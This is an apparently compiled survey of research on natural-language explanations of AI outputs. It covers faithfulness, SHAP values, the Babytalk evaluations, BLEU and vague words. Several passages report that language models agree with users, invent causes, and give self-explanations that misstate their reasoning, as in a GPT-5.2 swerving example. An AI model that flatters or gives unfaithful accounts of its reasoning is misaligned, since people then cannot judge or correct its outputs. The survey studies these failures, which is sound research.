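# Explaining AI Outputs in Natural Language: Evaluation, Vague Words, Narrative and Data Quality

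## The problem and the four challenges set out in 2019

A natural-language explanation is a written account of why an AI system produced a given output. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan, the applicant might read that her short credit history counted against her. When a hospital's model flags a patient, the doctor might read which test results raised the score. Developers can also explain a model with numbers, charts or highlighted words, which may be enough for an engineer. But a sentence commits its writer to more than a number does. "Your income was too low" presents one of perhaps forty reasons as the cause and leaves the reader to work out what "too low" means.

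Explainable AI (XAI) is the search for ways to show people how a model reaches its outputs. Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer, from data or from other text. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Ehud Reiter (2019) argued that good explanations in English require solving four NLG problems: how to evaluate the texts cheaply but reliably, how to use vague words without misleading, how to turn numerical reasoning into a narrative, and how to tell readers that poor data has weakened the result. Reiter mostly had in mind programs that explain another model's predictions. Language models that explain their own answers have since become common, and they raise a different difficulty.

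### Explanations of another model, and self-explanations

A model might estimate cancer risk from a patient's record and output only a number. To explain that number in sentences, developers add a separate writer, which may be a set of templates and rules or a language model that receives the inputs and the result. The writer did not make the prediction, so its explanation depends on the information it receives. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the case where developers train the writer on explanations that people wrote. The writer learns to produce convincing reasons, but nothing guarantees that they are the model's reasons.

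A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer. For example, a chatbot might say whether a patient should see a cardiologist and give its reasons. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that having one system supply both is an advantage. The model generates its reasons by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. Language models also tend to agree with their users, which makes the reasons sound right to them. Herrewijnen and colleagues are more hopeful about using language models to write explanations for other models, provided somebody checks the text, since the language model may over-interpret the figures, omit some or invent causes.

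Both cases raise doubts about faithfulness, which is whether the explanation agrees with what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons that she takes to be the model's own. Convincing but unfaithful reasons may be the worst thing to give her. She cannot judge faithfulness by reading carefully, because she would need to understand the model already, and then she would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

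Researchers therefore test faithfulness through behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a detail into the input and checks whether the decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if, and only if, the detail changed the decision. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. They gave 18 language models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. Five other models then saw a patient who differed in at most two features and guessed the original model's answer, once with its explanation and once without. The explanations reduced wrong guesses by between 11% and 37%. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations also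 improved people's guesses.

So self-explanations do carry information about the model. But for 5% to 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested, depending on the model, all five observers guessed wrong despite seeing the explanation. One of these explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight, on the principle that it should take no active measures when the numbers are equal. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men, although nothing in the wording of the principle suggested that it would.

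### Feature attributions and SHAP values

A text about another model's prediction often starts from a feature attribution: a set of numbers, one per input, for how much that input (or "feature") pushed the prediction up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a version called SHAP. They took it from the Shapley value in game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The values for one prediction add up to its difference from the average prediction:

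prediction = average prediction + sum of the SHAP values

With three features, this is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, where f(x) is the prediction for one person, φ₀ is the average prediction and the other three terms are the SHAP values. For example, an invented model of lung-cancer risk has an average prediction of 2% and predicts 6% for a 67-year-old smoker with no family history of the disease. The SHAP values might be +3.5 percentage points for smoking, +1 for age and −0.5 for family history, since 2 + 3.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.

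To calculate the values, one starts from the average prediction, with nothing known about the man, and reveals his features one at a time, noting how much each changes the expected prediction. The change can depend on the order, so each feature's value is its average change over all possible orders. Suppose that smoking adds 3 points when his age is unknown, but 4 points once it is known. Age comes before smoking in half of all possible orders, so the value for smoking is 3.5.

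Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of values has three properties together: the values add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof assumes a method of computing the prediction when some features are unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the choice of method is still open and that it matters. "+3.5 for smoking" compares the man with the model's average case, so a writer cannot infer from it that his risk would have been 3.5 points lower had he never smoked.

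### The oil-well report and the purposes of explanation

Reiter opens with a human-written explanation, picked at random from many similar ones in a 1993 report for an oil company that was deciding whether to drill. It assesses whether there is water or gas near the proposed well. A test brought up only "minor amounts of water", so water is probably not near. Pressure data suggest barriers about 65 and 250 metres away, so there could be a cap of gas above the oil. But the reservoir's pressure is 327.7 bar, and gas would start to bubble out of this oil only if the pressure fell to 273 bar, so a gas cap "seems unlikely".

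NLG researchers call the effect a text should have on its reader its communicative goal, such as helping her to decide, changing her behaviour or entertaining her. Here the goal is to support a drilling decision, and what counts as an error depends on that decision. A little water would not change it, so the passage is not wrong if a little water turns up. The readers are geologists and engineers, who know roughly how much "minor" allows. The writer arranges the facts into an argument, shows where the evidence changes direction, and admits doubt with words like "possibility". Reiter wants AI explanations to do all of this.

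He names three purposes for them: debugging, scrutability and trust. For debugging, LIME, an attribution method from 2016, was presented largely as a way for developers to choose between models and improve them. Scrutability is how well an explanation lets a reader detect that the AI is wrong. It matters most when the reader has information that the AI lacks, such as when a doctor can look at the patient but the system reads only the medical record. Trust matters because doctors and engineers who accept a recommendation are legally and morally liable for the outcome, and they will not use a system that they distrust.

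A text that builds trust may not improve scrutability. Fluent, plausible reasons can persuade a doctor to accept a wrong recommendation without showing her the inputs the model used. She needs those inputs to catch the error, for example by spotting an outdated test result or noticing that something she saw at the bedside is missing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

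Researchers on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, had encountered such conflicts earlier. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims: transparency, scrutability, trust, good decisions, persuasion, speed and satisfaction. In four studies with films and cameras, they tailored explanations to each user's tastes and compared people's opinions of an item after reading the explanation with their opinions after trying it or, as a substitute, reading reviews. Tailoring unexpectedly made the explanations less helpful for judging items, though it may have made users more satisfied.

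Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, asked crowd workers to recommend films to strangers and to write each explanation with one of the seven aims in mind. The recipients scored the explanations on all seven. Many of the scores were correlated, but scrutability was less correlated with the others. In recommender research, scrutability means being able to tell the system that it is wrong, beyond noticing the error. This evidence is only suggestive, because recipients gave their opinion on whether they could do this, and the researchers did not test it.

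An explanation can also be scrutable without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions with the system, even though the highlights have no connection with how it reached its answers.

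### One patient, four challenges

Reiter's main example is a man called John, who is white, 67 and a high-school graduate. He has smoked a pack a day for 50 years and has no family history of lung cancer. An online calculator gives him a 6% chance of developing the disease within six years. Explaining this result to John raises all four challenges.

For the narrative challenge, Reiter asks how a program can present a numerical model's reasoning as a narrative, with key messages linked by causal or argumentative relations, especially when the model combines many pieces of data at once, as regressions do. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he holds that people are uncomfortable with such reasoning when it is expressed in words, and that doctors have resisted regression models for this reason even where the models worked well. The plainest text lists the facts about John one after another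 and ends with the 6%. Reiter instead offers a single sentence that opens with John's five decades of smoking and concludes "so he may develop lung cancer even though" the disease does not run in his family.

Reiter admits that this sentence describes the model less accurately than the list. The model puts all of John's facts into one calculation without sorting them into good and bad, while the sentence leaves out his age, race and schooling and adds an argument. SHAP values, which from 2023 researchers had language models turn into stories, would partly support that argument. A positive value for smoking and a negative one for family history would justify the "even though", but they would not justify reading "so" as a statement about what causes cancer. The list is accurate mainly because it only gives the facts that went into the calculator, so John can't tell from it which ones counted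 most.

The narrative sentence also replaces the 6% with "may". Reiter favours vague words, which are words with borderline cases, because people think in qualitative terms. In his vague language challenge, he asks what algorithms and models could guide their use, and in particular how to avoid a reader taking a word in an unexpected way and understanding the situation less well. John could take "may" to mean one chance in twenty or close to an even chance. The choice of concepts causes similar trouble. In a leaf classification study that Reiter had helped with, an ecology professor struggled with explanations built on features he did not normally use.

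A developer who has both texts and wants to know which is better can cheaply show them to people and collect ratings. In his evaluation challenge, Reiter asks whether one can get reliable estimates of scrutability or trust "by simply asking users to read explanations" and judge these qualities. He also asks which subjects and questions give the best results, and whether somebody must check the explanations for accuracy first. John would probably rate the one-sentence version as clearer. But if he had worked with asbestos for years and the calculator had no question about it, he would have a fair chance of noticing the gap from the full list and a much smaller chance from the sentence. A clarity rating would not detect this difference. An experiment in which readers have to catch errors would detect it, but would cost more to run.

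The data quality challenge is how to tell users that an AI system is less accurate because of its training data, or because the input is incomplete or incorrect. Reiter's example for training data is a cancer model built on data from Americans, few of whom grow up malnourished or in extreme pollution, and then applied to a resident of Delhi who did. His example for input is a patient who does not know his family history, perhaps because he is adopted and has no contact with his birth parents. Many models will still return an answer. If John were this patient and the program assumed that no relative had the disease, the narrative sentence would present that assumption to him as fact. Reiter wants the explanation to flag the missing information so that the user can allow for it. He treats this separately from communicating probabilities, which is also hard (people struggle with what a 13% risk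 means) but has had far more attention.

Reiter offers no experiments to support these claims, and says only that people will "probably" understand the one-sentence version better. His text is a five-page workshop position paper that grew out of his July 2019 blog post, whose summary lists evaluation, "conceptual alignment" and narrative but not data quality. Other researchers still took up the list. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected research challenges from 58 papers and repeated Reiter's four almost unchanged, though they discussed data quality mainly in terms of how developers design a system. Reiter calls all four "generic NLG challenges" because they arise whenever a computer writes for a reader, as in the computer-generated reports on babies in intensive care that he and his colleagues produced for doctors, nurses and parents.

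## Before 2019: computer-written reports tested on their readers

The reports on babies came from Babytalk, a project at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh. Sensors on a baby in neonatal intensive care record heart rate, temperature and blood oxygen every second, and staff usually see the readings as graphs. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) traces the project to a 2005 experiment in which medical staff chose the correct treatment more often after reading a human-written summary than after looking at a graph. But some of those summaries took several hours to write, too long for doctors to produce them routinely, so Babytalk's researchers set out to generate them by computer.

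Babytalk's programs were data-to-text systems, which write reports from numbers and records, as weather-forecast generators do. They had no predictions to explain, but their developers still had to find out whether a report helped its reader. The developers discovered that a report could contain correct figures and still fail as a narrative.

### Three ways to evaluate a text

In a task-based evaluation, people use the text to perform a task, and researchers measure how well they do. In a rating study, people read the text and score it for qualities such as clarity or accuracy. An automatic metric scores the text without any reader, usually by comparing it with a reference text that a person wrote. In the lecture slides *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter considers task-based evaluation the best of the three but difficult to carry out.

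A task-based evaluation of a medical text needs doctors or nurses, realistic cases, and experts to decide the right answer for each case, but it can show whether people act better with the text than without it. A rating study is easier to run because it needs readers but no right answers. However, it only measures opinion. Once someone has written the reference texts, a metric takes very little effort to rerun, so developers can use it after every change to a program. Its scores are useful only if they predict what a good study with people would find.

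When the Babytalk team tested their first program, rating studies were the most common way to evaluate data-to-text systems. Reiter and colleagues knew of no earlier system whose developers had measured how well users made decisions from its texts.

### BT45: text against graphs

Portet, Reiter and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*, present this first program, BT45. It summarises about 45 minutes of a baby's data for staff who must decide on treatment, and it works in four stages:

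- Signal analysis detects patterns in the sensor readings, such as spikes.
- Data abstraction groups related events. In one case, staff tried three times between 13:53 and 14:09 to insert a line into a vein, and BT45 combined the six recorded insertions and removals into one event, a failed line insertion.
- Document planning decides which events to mention, mainly from rules about their medical importance and from causal links between them.
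- The final stage chooses the words and builds sentences, such as "There were 3 failed attempts to insert a peripheral venous line at 13:53."

To test BT45, the researchers took 24 recorded cases and made three versions of each: a graph, a summary by medical experts and a BT45 text. The experts left explicit medical interpretation out of their summaries, so they could not tell the reader what was wrong. Thirty-five doctors and nurses each saw eight cases in each version and had three minutes per case to choose which of 18 listed actions they would take. The test took up to 42 hours of clinical staff time, not counting the experts' preparation.

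For every case, the experts had marked each action as appropriate, neutral or inappropriate. A participant's score was the share of appropriate actions they ticked minus the share of inappropriate actions they ticked. The case with the failed line had four appropriate actions, two neutral ones and twelve inappropriate ones. A nurse who ticked two appropriate actions and one inappropriate one would score 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42.

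The average score was 0.39 with the human-written texts, 0.34 with BT45 and 0.33 with the graphs. The human-written texts did better than both BT45 and the graphs, which did not differ significantly from each other. The lead was modest. In the case above, a difference of 0.05 would mean one more appropriate action for every five participants. The differences were largest among junior nurses. BT45 was therefore already usable alongside graphs, or where staff could not see a graph, but Reiter and colleagues wanted to know what the human writers had done better.

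### Why the human texts did better

They sorted the cases by the action the experts considered most important. The BT45 texts did about as well as the human ones or slightly better for five of the eight actions, and much worse for the other three.

| Most important action | Score with human-written text | Score with BT45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
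| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Extubate (remove the breathing tube) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adjust CPAP (a form of breathing support) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The equipment cases involved faulty sensor readings. BT45's rules gave these readings low importance because they did not reflect changes in the baby's condition. That is sensible when the baby needs treatment, but here the reader needed to know about them. The human writer mentioned several implausible spikes and "several episodes of artefact", while the BT45 text for the same case mentioned one spike in blood oxygen and no artefacts. Reiter and colleagues suggest that the program might have to make its own diagnosis before choosing which facts to report, though they doubt whether this is feasible or even desirable.

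In the temperature cases, the human and BT45 texts often had similar content but arranged it differently. Each baby had one sensor on the chest and another on a toe. A human writer described the two readings together, writing "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down", where T2 is the toe temperature. BT45 gave both starting temperatures in one paragraph and the fall in toe temperature in the next. Across all 24 cases, three paragraphs in the human texts mentioned one temperature without the other, compared with 18 in the BT45 texts. BT45 also gave a poor overview of the whole period, which did the most harm when little had happened and the right decision was to leave the baby alone.

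Some BT45 texts were confusing even though each sentence was correct. One reported that blood oxygen "suddenly decreased" to 8.1 and, two sentences later, that it "suddenly decreased" to 9.3. The reading had risen to about 19 in between, but BT45 omitted it after correctly classifying it as a sensor fault. Participants complained that the sequence made no sense. Times were also confusing because BT45 dated a group of events by when the group began. If the third attempt to insert the line, at 14:08, had succeeded, BT45 would have reported a successful insertion at 13:53.

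Two discourse analysts from Edinburgh, Andy McKinlay and Chris McVittie, compared some of the texts and found that the human ones had much better narrative structure. They used the linguist William Labov's definition of narrative, an account of real experience that also helps the listener make sense of what happened. The human writers linked related events into a coherent whole, but the BT45 texts did not, and they had no conclusion.

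Reiter and colleagues concluded that many of BT45's problems were problems of narrative. This diagnosis fits the temperatures, the missing overview, the breaks in continuity and the misleading times. It fits less well for the equipment cases, which had the largest gap in scores, because BT45 had selected the wrong facts and linking them better would not have helped. The researchers based their diagnosis on inspecting texts after the experiment. They did not fix the faults one at a time and retest the texts, so nobody knows how much of the gap a better narrative would have closed.

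### BT-Nurse on the ward

In 2012, Hunter, Freer and colleagues described BT-Nurse, another Babytalk program, in *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care*. It summarised a baby's breathing and circulation over a whole shift for the nurse taking over. The researchers tested it under supervision for two months at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. A research nurse first checked each text for anything that could harm the baby's care, and rejected none. The incoming nurse then read the text and rated it on three-point scales. According to Reiter, 54 nurses took part in 165 trials and found 90% of the texts understandable, 70% accurate and 60% helpful.

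These percentages cannot show that Babytalk's narratives had improved since BT45, although they look better than its score of 0.34, because the two results are not comparable. The BT45 score can be judged against the scores for graphs and human-written texts in the same experiment. BT-Nurse had no such control. The nurses might have rated a graph or a colleague's notes as more helpful, and nobody measured whether the texts changed how the nurses cared for the babies. The texts were also very different, as a BT-Nurse report could run to five pages.

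The ward study was more realistic, since the nurses were about to look after the babies they were reading about. They most often asked for more information, and some of their comments exposed software bugs. BT45's readers had only the recorded case, and their repeated complaints were about layout and continuity. Understandably, these complaints did not include the missing sensor faults, where BT45 lost most, because readers could hardly object to the absence of facts they had no way of knowing.

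*Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* covers both performance and opinion in its evaluation of a program that wrote histories of cancer patients. The paper reports that the summaries made clinicians significantly more efficient in certain critical settings and that the clinicians liked them very much.

### Biran and McKeown's explanations of predictions

In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) generated narratives to explain a machine learning model's predictions and tested how these affected readers' decisions. They argued that people without technical training would not understand how such a model works, however transparent it was. Their program therefore describes the evidence behind a prediction and the role of each piece.

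The program starts from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a more complex model, developers can first fit a linear approximation around the single prediction, as LIME does. The program then calculates two numbers for each feature:

effect = weight × the feature's value in this case

importance = weight × the feature's average value among training examples of the predicted class

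A feature's effect is what it contributed to this prediction, and its importance is what it usually contributes to such predictions. Suppose a model labels a woman who has never smoked as at high risk of lung cancer. If the weight for each daily pack is 0.8 and people in the high-risk class smoke one pack a day on average, smoking has an importance of 0.8 but an effect of zero in her case.

Next, the program sorts each feature's importance and effect into high positive, low and high negative. It sets the threshold for high importance from the smallest group of features that accounts for more than 75% of the total, separately for positive and negative features. It sets the thresholds for effects in the same way. The combination of importance and effect gives each feature its role in the narrative. A feature with high importance and a high effect is "normal evidence", and one with low importance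 but a high effect is "exceptional evidence". Smoking, in the woman's case, is "missing evidence": the model has data showing that she does not smoke, but a contribution that it usually relies on is absent. The reader might therefore distrust the prediction, or decide that the remaining evidence must be unusually strong. Features that count against the prediction have matching roles. The program drops features with low importance and a low effect.

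Each role has five sentence templates. One is "[feature] exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction". The program can add a short definition of a feature from Wikipedia. It can also link two pieces of evidence on the same side with a phrase such as "In addition", or present evidence for and against as a contrast. A statistical model of how such links follow each other in text helps determine the order.

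These links are argumentative, and the program does not attempt causal ones. Biran and McKeown acknowledge that the program can miss important evidence when several features carry much the same information, because each feature may have a low weight even if they are important together.

Biran and McKeown trained a model on two years of share prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall over ten business days. The model's predictions made on the day after the training period were right 58.5% of the time. Biran and McKeown took its predictions for 487 large American companies on 7 July 2016 and hid the companies' names. Thirty-three crowd workers with no special knowledge of investment then made 1,948 decisions about whether to buy or avoid a stock. The workers saw the prediction alone, or with a chart of the key features, a generated text, or both. The two who made the most virtual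 money received a bonus.

| | Prediction only | With chart | With text | With text and chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Bought stocks that rose | 56.6% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Said the information helped | 45.8% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Every kind of explanation significantly improved the decisions, and text with a chart helped more than the chart alone. Text alone and the chart alone did not differ significantly, much as BT45's texts had done about as well as the graphs. Biran and McKeown concluded that their texts help people judge whether a prediction is correct, which is what Reiter calls scrutability.

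However, the scores are very low for a choice between two options, where random guessing would be right half the time. The published figures imply that about 79% of the stocks rose, so someone who bought every stock would have been right 79% of the time. The crowd workers bought only about 22% of the stocks when they saw just the prediction, and about 31% when they had text and a chart. Because most stocks rose, buying nine more per hundred would add about five correct decisions even if people picked the stocks at random. Most of the eight-point improvement could therefore come from greater willingness to buy rather than better judgement. Even the workers who had text and a chart bought stocks that rose less often than the experiment's stocks as a whole.

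Biran and McKeown also report that people followed the model less often when they had text and a chart (81% of the time) than when they had only the prediction (85%), and suggest that the explanations helped people notice the model's errors. But these agreement figures are doubtful. The paper also reports that the model predicted a rise for slightly more than half of the stocks, so people who bought only 22% must have departed from it at least 28% of the time, rather than the 15% that the 85% figure implies.

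When given text and a chart, people said the information had helped them in 84% of cases, but fewer than a third of their decisions were right. The combination would therefore have looked successful in a study that collected only ratings.

### Early doubts about BLEU

Automatic metrics also had problems. BLEU, which came from machine translation, scores a text by the word sequences it shares with a reference text. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics for Automatically Evaluating Natural Language Generation Systems* (2009), Reiter and Belz compared BLEU and similar metrics with oil industry workers' ratings of weather forecasts that several programs had written for oil rigs. Reiter reports that the program the workers preferred, SumTime-Hybrid, came fourth by BLEU. A program gets a lower BLEU score for writing "by late evening" where the human forecaster wrote "by midnight",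 whichever phrase readers prefer.

The earlier BT45 experiment supported the same conclusion as the ranking of weather programs, which would be weak evidence alone. The experiment measured decisions instead of opinions. Reiter and colleagues listed the events that each text mentioned and measured the overlap between the BT45 and human versions of a case on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was only 0.21, and BT45 texts with greater overlap did not score closer to the human texts. They also compared the structure of the texts, but they contradict themselves about the result, reporting a correlation with the scores and then concluding that structural differences are a poor guide to effectiveness.

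Reiter published *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* in 2018. He lists it among several papers that found a poor correlation between metrics and human evaluation, and advises researchers never to use a metric as their main evaluation of an NLG system. An explanation that copied a long reference text but named the wrong feature as the main reason would still share most of its words with the reference, so a metric based on word overlap could score it highly.

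## Before 2019: what vague words mean and how readers take them

Babytalk and the weather-forecast generators turned numbers into words, and many of those words were vague. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where competent speakers cannot say whether it applies. A man of 6 foot 6 is tall and a man of 5 foot 2 is not, but no height between them marks where "tall" begins. Philosophers illustrate this with the sorites paradox. A man ten feet in height is tall, and a man a thousandth of an inch shorter must be tall too. Repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that a man one inch in height is tall, although no single step looks wrong. "Many" and "probably" lead to the same paradox.

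Ambiguity differs from vagueness in that an ambiguous word has several separate meanings. For example, a "positive" result can be good news or, in a medical test, a sign of disease. Once the reader knows which meaning applies, the ambiguity is gone.

Uncertainty is about the facts. Nobody knows whether John, the smoker in Reiter's example, will develop lung cancer, but "6%" is a precise measure of that uncertainty. Calling the 6% "low" adds vagueness, even if the figure is perfectly accurate. A statement can also be precise without being very informative. "Between 5% and 15%" gives less detail than "13%", but it is still precise because every number is clearly either inside or outside the range.

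### Membership functions

Fuzzy logic lets programs handle borderline cases. For each word, a developer defines a membership function, which gives the word a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for every number it might describe.

As an illustration, suppose that "low risk" is fully true up to 5% and falls in a straight line to 0 at 15%, while "moderate risk" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. For a risk of p per cent between 5 and 15:

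low(p) = (15 − p) / 10

moderate(p) = (p − 5) / 10

A 13% risk is then 0.2 "low" and 0.8 "moderate", so the program writes "moderate". These degrees measure how well each word fits, so 0.8 means that "moderate" fits 13% fairly well, not that there is an 80% chance the risk is moderate.

Although the membership functions change gradually, the program switches abruptly from "low" to "moderate" at 10%, where the two lines cross. A patient with a risk of 9.9% reads "low" and one with 10.1% reads "moderate", and neither can tell from the word how close their risk is to the cutoff.

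A reader with other boundaries can be badly misled. A doctor on a ward where most patients are very ill might consider anything up to 20% low and take "moderate" to mean about 30%. When the program writes "moderate" for a 13% risk, she pictures a risk more than twice as high and may order tests she would otherwise have skipped. She has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, because "moderate risk" is an ordinary phrase that she believes she understands. Even a reader who shares the program's boundaries could not work out the 13%, since the program also writes "moderate" for 11% and 15%.

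### Lipman's case against vague words

A program that has the number could print it instead of using a vague word. In *Why is Language Vague?*, a paper he first wrote in 1999, the economist Barton Lipman (2025) asks why people, too, do not use more precise language. His whole abstract is "I don't know," but he argues in the paper that standard game theory cannot explain vague words when speaker and listener want the same outcome.

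In Lipman's model, a speaker observes a fact, such as a man's height, and chooses a word from a limited list. The listener, who cannot see the height, hears the word and acts. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the height and the action. Language is precise if the speaker follows a definite rule, such as saying "tall" for everyone over 6 feet. The listener can then infer exactly which heights the word covers.

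To represent vagueness, Lipman lets the speaker choose at random between rules. Suppose that rule A puts the boundary at 6 foot and rule B at 6 foot 2. A man of 6 foot 1 is then a borderline case, whom the speaker sometimes calls tall and sometimes doesn't. If she follows rule A with probability q, and the listener's responses stay the same, their expected payoff is

q × payoff of A + (1 − q) × payoff of B

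Using a word vaguely amounts to mixing two precise rules for when to use it, so the average result cannot be better than that of the better rule. Always following the better rule is therefore at least as good, and the listener may do better still by adjusting to it. This means vague language can at best equal precise language, however few words the speaker has.

Lipman imagines someone describing Mr X to a friend who must find him at the airport. The speaker knows Mr X's height but has only two words to choose from when describing it. The friend can see who is taller than whom, but cannot measure anyone. The best language has one word for heights below the population median and another for heights above it. The friend approaches the shortest person on hearing the first word and the tallest on hearing the second. If two other people are waiting and all heights between the minimum and maximum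 are equally likely, the friend picks the right man 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess.

Lipman considers several natural objections. One is that speakers often cannot judge a height exactly, but they could still use precise words for their estimates. Another is that "tall" must suit both newborn babies and basketball players, but the language could have a precise boundary for each, say 15 inches and 6 foot 10. A third is that people may not be able to remember so many boundaries. Lipman finds this plausible, but knows of no model in which a vague meaning is easier to remember than a precise one. The last is that people may only be able to learn words from examples, but anyone unsure about "tall" could consult a dictionary and a tape measure.

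Lipman thinks that vagueness is obviously useful and that the models are missing something. His most ambitious suggestion is that people do not have precise beliefs to communicate, because "they have a vague view of the world". This cannot justify vague words in an explanation of a 13% prediction, because the program has an exact figure, so any justification would have to depend on something about the reader.

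Later work looks for what the models are missing. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) argue that a vague word can convey the shape of a speaker's uncertainty. Lipman replies that this helps only if stating one's probabilities directly is harder, which it usually is for a person but hardly ever for a program. In *Vague language and context dependence*, Lim and Wu broaden the definition of vagueness to include words whose meaning changes with context, and they find in laboratory experiments that people can communicate effectively with such words. But both sides must know the context, and a patient who reads "moderate" may not know whether the program compared him with other smokers or with everyone.

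### Van Deemter's replies

Kees van Deemter, a computational linguist then at Aberdeen, defended vague words in a 2009 paper and in his book *Not Exactly: In Praise of Vagueness*. Green and van Deemter (2011), in *Vagueness as Cost Reduction*, summarise several of his reasons:

- A vague word can be precise enough in context. If only one man at the airport stands out by his height, "the tall guy" identifies him and nobody has to measure anything.
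- It can leave out useless detail, as when a nurse says "a high temperature" instead of "39.82 degrees".
- It can convey a judgement. "Expensive" tells the listener that a price is high for what is on offer, while the price alone may not.
- It may take less effort to understand.

Van Deemter also argued that vague words help people search when speakers differ on where a word's boundary lies. Someone looking for a "tall" man can start with the tallest and work down, without knowing what height the speaker counts as tall.

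Some of these benefits matter little for explanations of AI outputs. The program has already made the measurement, so a vague word doesn't save that work. A range such as "between 39 and 40 degrees" can also leave out detail without being vague. The judgement is more valuable, because a patient may have no idea whether 13% is high for his age, but a precise comparison such as "higher than the average for men of your age" could also help him. The remaining claim, about effort, is close to Reiter's reason for wanting vague words in explanations, and Matt Green and van Deemter tested it.

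### The dot experiments

In their experiments, people saw squares containing different numbers of dots and had to choose one as quickly as they could while avoiding errors. A precise instruction might be "Choose the square with seven dots", and a vague one "Choose the square with many dots".

The first experiment was a pilot with 25 participants and two squares of fewer than ten dots each. Vague instructions gave no overall advantage. If either square had four dots or fewer, people were faster and more accurate with the precise instruction, probably because they recognise such small numbers without counting. With larger numbers, they were faster with the vague instruction, but only when it referred to the square with more dots.

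The second experiment used larger numbers, such as 25 and 40, and 20 people took part. This time people did clearly better with the vague instructions. They took 930 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,246 with the precise instructions, and made errors 4.5% of the time instead of 9.3%. The advantage shrank as the difference between the squares grew, and disappeared for the largest differences.

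This looked like good evidence for vague words, but Green and van Deemter saw two problems with it. With only two squares, "many dots" had no borderline case, since it could only mean the fuller one. And every precise instruction contained a number, while no vague instruction did. In the third experiment, 30 people therefore saw three squares, with for example 16, 25 and 34 dots, and received four kinds of instruction:

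| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| With a number | the square with 16 dots | a square with about 20 dots |
| Without a number | the square with the fewest dots | a square with few dots |

People took about 1.9 seconds when the instruction had no number and 3.8 seconds when it had one. Vagueness made no reliable difference to their speed in either case. Numbers also made people more likely to choose the middle square (30% of the time, compared with 3% without a number). That square was the borderline case for vague instructions and an error for precise ones.

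There was still another possible explanation. People must estimate how many dots each square has to find "the square with 16 dots", but they need only compare the squares to find "the square with the fewest dots". Green and van Deemter (2013), in *The utility of vagueness*, tested this with 38 people and put a number in every instruction. People were faster when they could compare ("fewer than 20 dots") than when they had to match a number ("6 dots"), and vagueness again had no overall effect. "Far fewer than 20" was slightly faster than "fewer than 20". Green and van Deemter suspect this was because it left fewer squares to choose from. With squares of 6, 15 and 24 dots, only the first has far fewer than 20.

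Green and van Deemter concluded that the benefits of vague words may come from features that usually accompany vagueness, such as avoiding numbers and allowing comparisons. They also doubted that some studies that seem to favour vagueness tested it at all. Peters and colleagues asked people to judge hospitals from numbers with or without labels like "fair" and "good". The labels helped, but they had no borderline cases, because lines on the display showed exactly where each category began and ended. Bisantz and colleagues did use vague phrases, such as "fairly unlikely", in an experiment where people bet on stocks, and found no effect of vagueness.

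These results weaken Reiter's claim that vague words make explanations easier to understand, though they support his preference for words over numbers. They do not settle the question for explanations, because choosing a square takes a few seconds and has no consequences. The experiments also measured only readers' effort, not whether they understood a risk or made a better decision. Participants could see the dots for themselves, whereas a patient who reads "moderate risk" has nothing to check the word against.

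### Forecasters who meant different things by "evening"

Researchers on the SumTime project at Aberdeen, which built a generator of weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs, set out to learn what time phrases mean. *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases from a Parallel Text-Data Corpus* (Reiter and Sripada, 2003) used 1,119 forecasts by five professional forecasters and the simulated weather data they had worked from. The data gave the wind's direction and speed every three hours. If a forecast said that the wind would change to a certain direction and speed "by midday", the researchers looked for the entry with those values and noted its time. They matched 2,539 phrases this way.

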